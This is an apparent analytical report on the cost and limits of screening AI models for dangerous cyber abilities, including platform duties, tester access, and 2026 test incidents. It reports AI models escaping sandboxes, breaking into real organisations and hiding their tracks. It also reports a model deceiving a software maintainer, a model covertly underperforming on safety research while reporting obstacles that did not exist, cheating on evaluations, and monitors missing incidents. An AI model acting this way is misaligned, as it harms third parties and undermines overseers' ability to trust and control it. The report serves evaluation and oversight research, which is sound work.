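The follow-up tests account for almost the whole bill, so it can be worth paying more for a first test with fewer false alarms.

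| First test | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, catches 90%, 5% false alarms | 9 | about 500 | $4.1 million |
| $10, catches 99%, 20% false alarms | about 10 | about 2,000 | $15.8 million |
| $50, catches 90%, 1% false alarms | 9 | about 100 | $1.3 million |
| No first test | 10 (if the full screen is perfect) | none | $78 million |

The $50 test costs five times as much per model but reduces the total cost by two-thirds. Lowering the trigger, as in the second row, nearly quadruples the total cost and finds at most one more dangerous model. Finding the one dangerous model that the original test missed would require spending $74 million to screen the 9,491 models it had cleared.

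The dangerous models may also be related. If all ten are near-identical copies of one original, the first test will tend to flag all of them or none. The platform would still catch nine on average, but it would have about a one in ten chance of missing all ten.

The example assumes that the follow-up test is always right, but the $7,800 screen covers only cyber abilities and involves no retraining. Adding a $200 fine-tune for each flagged model would cost only about $100,000 more. Spending $1 million per flagged model, the scale OpenAI imagined, would cost $509 million. So a platform couldn't plausibly run a worst-case study on every flagged model, even after a first test has removed 95% of the models.

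Screening new uploads would add a continuing cost of about $148 million a year, assuming 1,000 new models a day at the example's average of $407 each. A platform would have to exempt most new models, for example because they are too small to be dangerous or because it has already tested a refusal-free version of the original model.

### Should platforms have to screen?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that governments should review open-weight models and ban those that fail. The Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy thinks a ban could work because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the models on rented cloud servers, and American law can reach both kinds of company. Some people would still find banned models, but ordinary users and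 businesses would have little reason to look for them.

Refusals are a poor basis for judging an open-weight model safe, because users can strip its safeguards in minutes. Critics often conclude that reviewing such models is pointless, but their objection doesn't apply to tests of what a model can do without safeguards.

The objection that weights can spread beyond any platform's control is harder to answer. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights are shared worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. Hugging Face noted in its 2024 comments to a US government agency that people can also share weights directly or through torrents, which pass files between users' computers without a central host. The developer xAI released its Grok model by torrent. A platform can't update or withdraw files shared in these ways.

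Yet Hugging Face also wrote that removing a model from a platform, or limiting who can download it, can drastically reduce its availability. Both claims can be true, because a determined group will look for a torrent, while someone acting on impulse may give up when the model isn't on the usual site. The 13 million downloads suggest that many people want models without refusals, but they don't measure how many would have gone elsewhere to get them. The most capable models are hard to run without expensive machines, so cloud companies may be able to stop some users who already have the files from running them.

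Platform duties can also hurt defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes what happened after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI help analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A rule that removed every model with strong cyber skills would make such help harder for defenders to get. Restricting downloads to approved users would hurt them less, although the platform would have to decide whom to approve.

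A duty to test every copy would be expensive, and on the assumed figures nearly all alarms would be false. A narrower duty looks more reasonable. Before listing a large new model, a platform could require the developer's test results for a version with refusals removed, and run its own tests if the developer has no results. Most of the cost would then fall on the developer, which knows the model best and can test it before anyone else has a copy. A developer could avoid the check by releasing the model as a torrent, but would lose the visibility of a large platform.

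When a platform tests a model probably matters more than how thoroughly it tests. A check before listing can prevent many copies of a dangerous model, whereas removing the model after people have copied it only makes it harder to find. Platforms would still have to watch for copies that users later train to be more dangerous, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably at the scale of Hugging Face.

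## What testers report from real campaigns

A tester must finish all 780 runs of the $7,800 screen before the release date. By late July 2026, some outside testers had only days to study a new model, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many also shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap. In April 2025, METR had three weeks for its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

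### Days instead of weeks

Suppose a developer gives testers five days and a connection that handles 2 million tokens a minute (both figures are assumed). One tester using it alone could finish 288 runs of 50 million tokens, or three to four for each of the 78 tasks. If three testers share the connection equally, each gets 96 runs, barely more than one per task, and one failed run rules out only success rates above 95%.

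At 2.5 million tokens per run, all 780 runs would take about two days, even on the shared connection. Testers who are short of time therefore have a strong reason to choose this small budget, although it is too small to show what a model can do on the longest tasks.

A bigger grant wouldn't get testers more access, because the developer sets the limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan thinks this is why deadlines are short and connections are limited. It also gives testers a reason not to complain in public, so it is hard to know how common these problems are.

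Harder tests are also expensive to build. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that the company would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost $0.5 million to $1 million, more than the entire Virology Capabilities Test cost, and each would stop being useful as a test once it became public. One frontier developer suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would expose real systems to the test.

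### The US voluntary framework

An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a more formal arrangement for early access. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor, but doesn't plan to publish the details.

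Thirty days is much longer than the testers who spoke to Axios had. The 50-million-token screen would take 13.5 days on the assumed connection if one tester had sole use of it, and 41 days if three testers shared it. A month is too short for a laboratory trial with novices, though the framework covers only cyber ability. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the tests would apply only to top-tier models from US developers. That would exclude Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which CAISI had already tested in July.

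Safety advocates object to the secrecy because regulators don't approve medicines or test cars by secret methods, and because the public can't judge the government's ability to test models without seeing how the tests work. But according to the Semafor column, there is little to hide yet, because nobody has a settled way to certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government early notice of new abilities, and officials would want to keep that information private if it was useful for attacking or defending networks.

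The strongest case for secrecy is for the tasks themselves, because published tasks can leak into training data. It is harder to justify withholding the number of runs, the token budget and the result that would prompt further action. Those details would tell an attacker very little, and without them a statement that a model has passed is almost impossible to interpret. An earlier programme of voluntary testing by CAISI had the same problem. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it was unclear what standards the agency would use.

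### Tests that reached real systems

Cyber testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. The test environment then has to confine any attack. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached real systems in three different ways.

OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) adds that the agents tried to cover their tracks.

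Anthropic responded by reviewing its records of 141,006 runs in which a model might have got online (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion.

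Reading all those runs by hand would have taken about 23,500 hours and cost $2.35 million, at the earlier rates of ten minutes per transcript and $100 an hour. Anthropic instead used automated searches, which found the three incidents in a day but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found a fourth incident, from January, in that set and had then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

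AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the models internet access to match what a capable attacker would have. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

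| Tester | How models got online | Scale | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out through an unknown flaw | Several models | Hugging Face disclosed a breach, which OpenAI later confirmed |
| Anthropic | A partner's test machines were connected by mistake | 4 incidents in 7 runs | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
| AISI | AISI allowed internet access | 10 of 122 runs | A security alert flagged unusual outgoing data |

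Anthropic's rate, about one run in 23,500 in the first review, isn't comparable with AISI's rate of one in 12, because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of cyber test, while all of AISI's runs came from a single exercise with open internet access. That exercise was also difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

The same faults can make test results misleading. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target. A scoring program would count such a run as a failure, although it is weak evidence about the model's ability. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Those runs weren't independent, so a calculation such as the 3/n rule would overstate the evidence they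 provide.

### Realism against safety

AISI had allowed internet access in its cyber tests to make them more realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look things up. It judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

A model that succeeds without internet access clearly has the ability, so an alarming result from a sealed environment is still convincing. For example, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the two Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy range with the internet off. A failure in a sealed environment is less reassuring, because the model may only have lacked a tool that an attacker could download in a minute.

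A first-pass screen can therefore start in a sealed range and add resources only when a model fails. Testers can copy common tools and reference pages into the range, or allow connections to a short list of approved sites. Neither measure reproduces the whole internet, so some doubt will remain about what a model could do with full access. For a screen, that doubt seems better than testing an unreleased model on strangers' computers.

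Clearer instructions would help too, but they aren't enough. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were off limits. But when AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra that kind of instruction, the model still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets outside the permitted area, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

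### The cost of containment

Anthropic also lost testing time when it stopped all its cyber tests on July 23. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, internal tests restarted fairly soon, but outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks" and had resumed by August 31.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for roughly two months. On October 1, 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most evaluation work. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI was still able to test GPT-6 Astra in simulation during the pause, before the model's public release in September.

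Containment also takes staff. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each costs $400,000 a year (an assumption), that is $5 million a month, or about 640 times the price of the example screen. Only some of that work concerns test environments, so the comparison exaggerates the cost of containing tests, but precautions can still cost far more than tokens.

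Anthropic now expects outside testers who use its models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their systems, keep the internet off by default and monitor tests continuously. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that they must also check whether each task is possible.

Continuous monitoring need not be very expensive if another model does it. In the earlier 50-million-token example, only about 2 million tokens of each run were new text. A monitor that read the new text once at the Opus 5 input price would cost $10 per run, or $7,800 for 780 runs. That would add about 22% to the $35,800 bill for running the screen on Opus 5. A monitor that had to reread earlier parts of a run would cost more.

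When Anthropic tested its new monitoring tools on past incidents, the live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But the monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model can do harm during training or internal tests. The 2026 incidents support this argument for cyber ability. They are also a reason to screen models during training, though these early tests need the same containment as later ones.

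### Models that do less than they can

Containment doesn't help if a model holds back effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on programming tasks when they were presented as AI safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items then, and about 16% when the work was presented as research into making models more capable. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

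OpenAI began investigating in August, after staff noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the two versions of each task had the same technical content and differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation. The researchers then removed suspicious runs from the comparison, one type at a time.

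| Runs included | Gap between the two framings |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Open refusals removed | 5 points |
| Stated decisions to withhold help also removed | 4.7 points |
| Any mention of ethical doubt also removed | 0.75 points |

Excluding refusals would have removed only one of the six points, and searching the model's written reasoning for a decision to hold back would have removed another 0.3. Ethical doubt was a much better warning sign, but it is also common in ordinary work. It appeared in 7.9% of safety requests from OpenAI's own staff and 2.9% of requests about capabilities. A stated decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in only 0.25% and 0.11% of these requests, respectively.

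The result doesn't show that Astra hides dangerous abilities. The tasks involved AI research, not attacks or pathogens, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model was underperforming to influence decisions about its release. Astra's success on Zero Energy also suggests that it doesn't generally conceal its cyber skills. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's Marcus Williams, who thinks the model probably finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause and can't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

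Even so, misuse tests seem likely to provoke the same reluctance, because they involve producing working attacks or helping with dangerous biology, which should raise more ethical doubt than most safety research does. Suppose a model could solve a cyber task in 20% of runs, and reluctance reduced its success rate by the same proportion as in OpenAI's study, to 12.5%. The chance of ten runs all failing would rise from 11% to 26%. Testers would overestimate the expected cost per success by 60%, and extra runs wouldn't correct either figure.

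Testers could adapt OpenAI's method by presenting each task once as a misuse test and once as routine software work. Running the example screen twice would cost $15,600. If the runs were independent, the comparison would have about a 94% chance of detecting a difference as large as 10% versus 16%. It would miss a model that was equally reluctant under both framings, and some tasks are hard to present as routine work.

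Without a check like this, an unexpected drop in scores is hard to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on thezvi, the same blogger notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Among the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. The blogger suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, deliberately or not. That is possible, but different tests often disagree, and these results don't show which explanation is correct.

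Cheating causes the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. In 2025, METR caught o3 exploiting flaws in the scoring in about 1% to 2% of its test runs. Testers therefore have to read at least some of the successful transcripts as well as the failed ones.

### Models that recognise tests

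A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied this by editing models' written reasoning. The models covertly broke rules more often when the researchers removed statements that the situation was a test, and less often when they added such statements, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

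Newer models show more signs of recognizing that they are being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the true rate of recognition may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognition than GPT-6 Astra.

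The 41.1% figure would mean more beside the rate at which Astra's outputs include the same statement during real work. Models can mistake a real setting for a test as well as the reverse. In July, Anthropic accepted that its models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation in its incidents, but in September it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers had replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statement that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it took the setting to be real.

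Recognition matters most in tests of conduct, which ask whether a model will stay within its instructions. Two such tests gave opposite results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI had based its test on the Hugging Face incident and had trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably, so the model may have learned to behave well in similar situations without becoming more careful in general. The two tests also differed in their tasks and settings. AISI names test recognition as the main limitation of its own result. A model that recognizes a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks the targets aren't real.

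For a misuse screen, AISI's 29.2% figure is still informative, because a model can't complete an attack beyond its ability, whether or not it recognises the test. A low score is harder to trust when the model may have recognised the test and held back. Making tests less recognisable would help but is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was running, but the agent still identified the institute by name.
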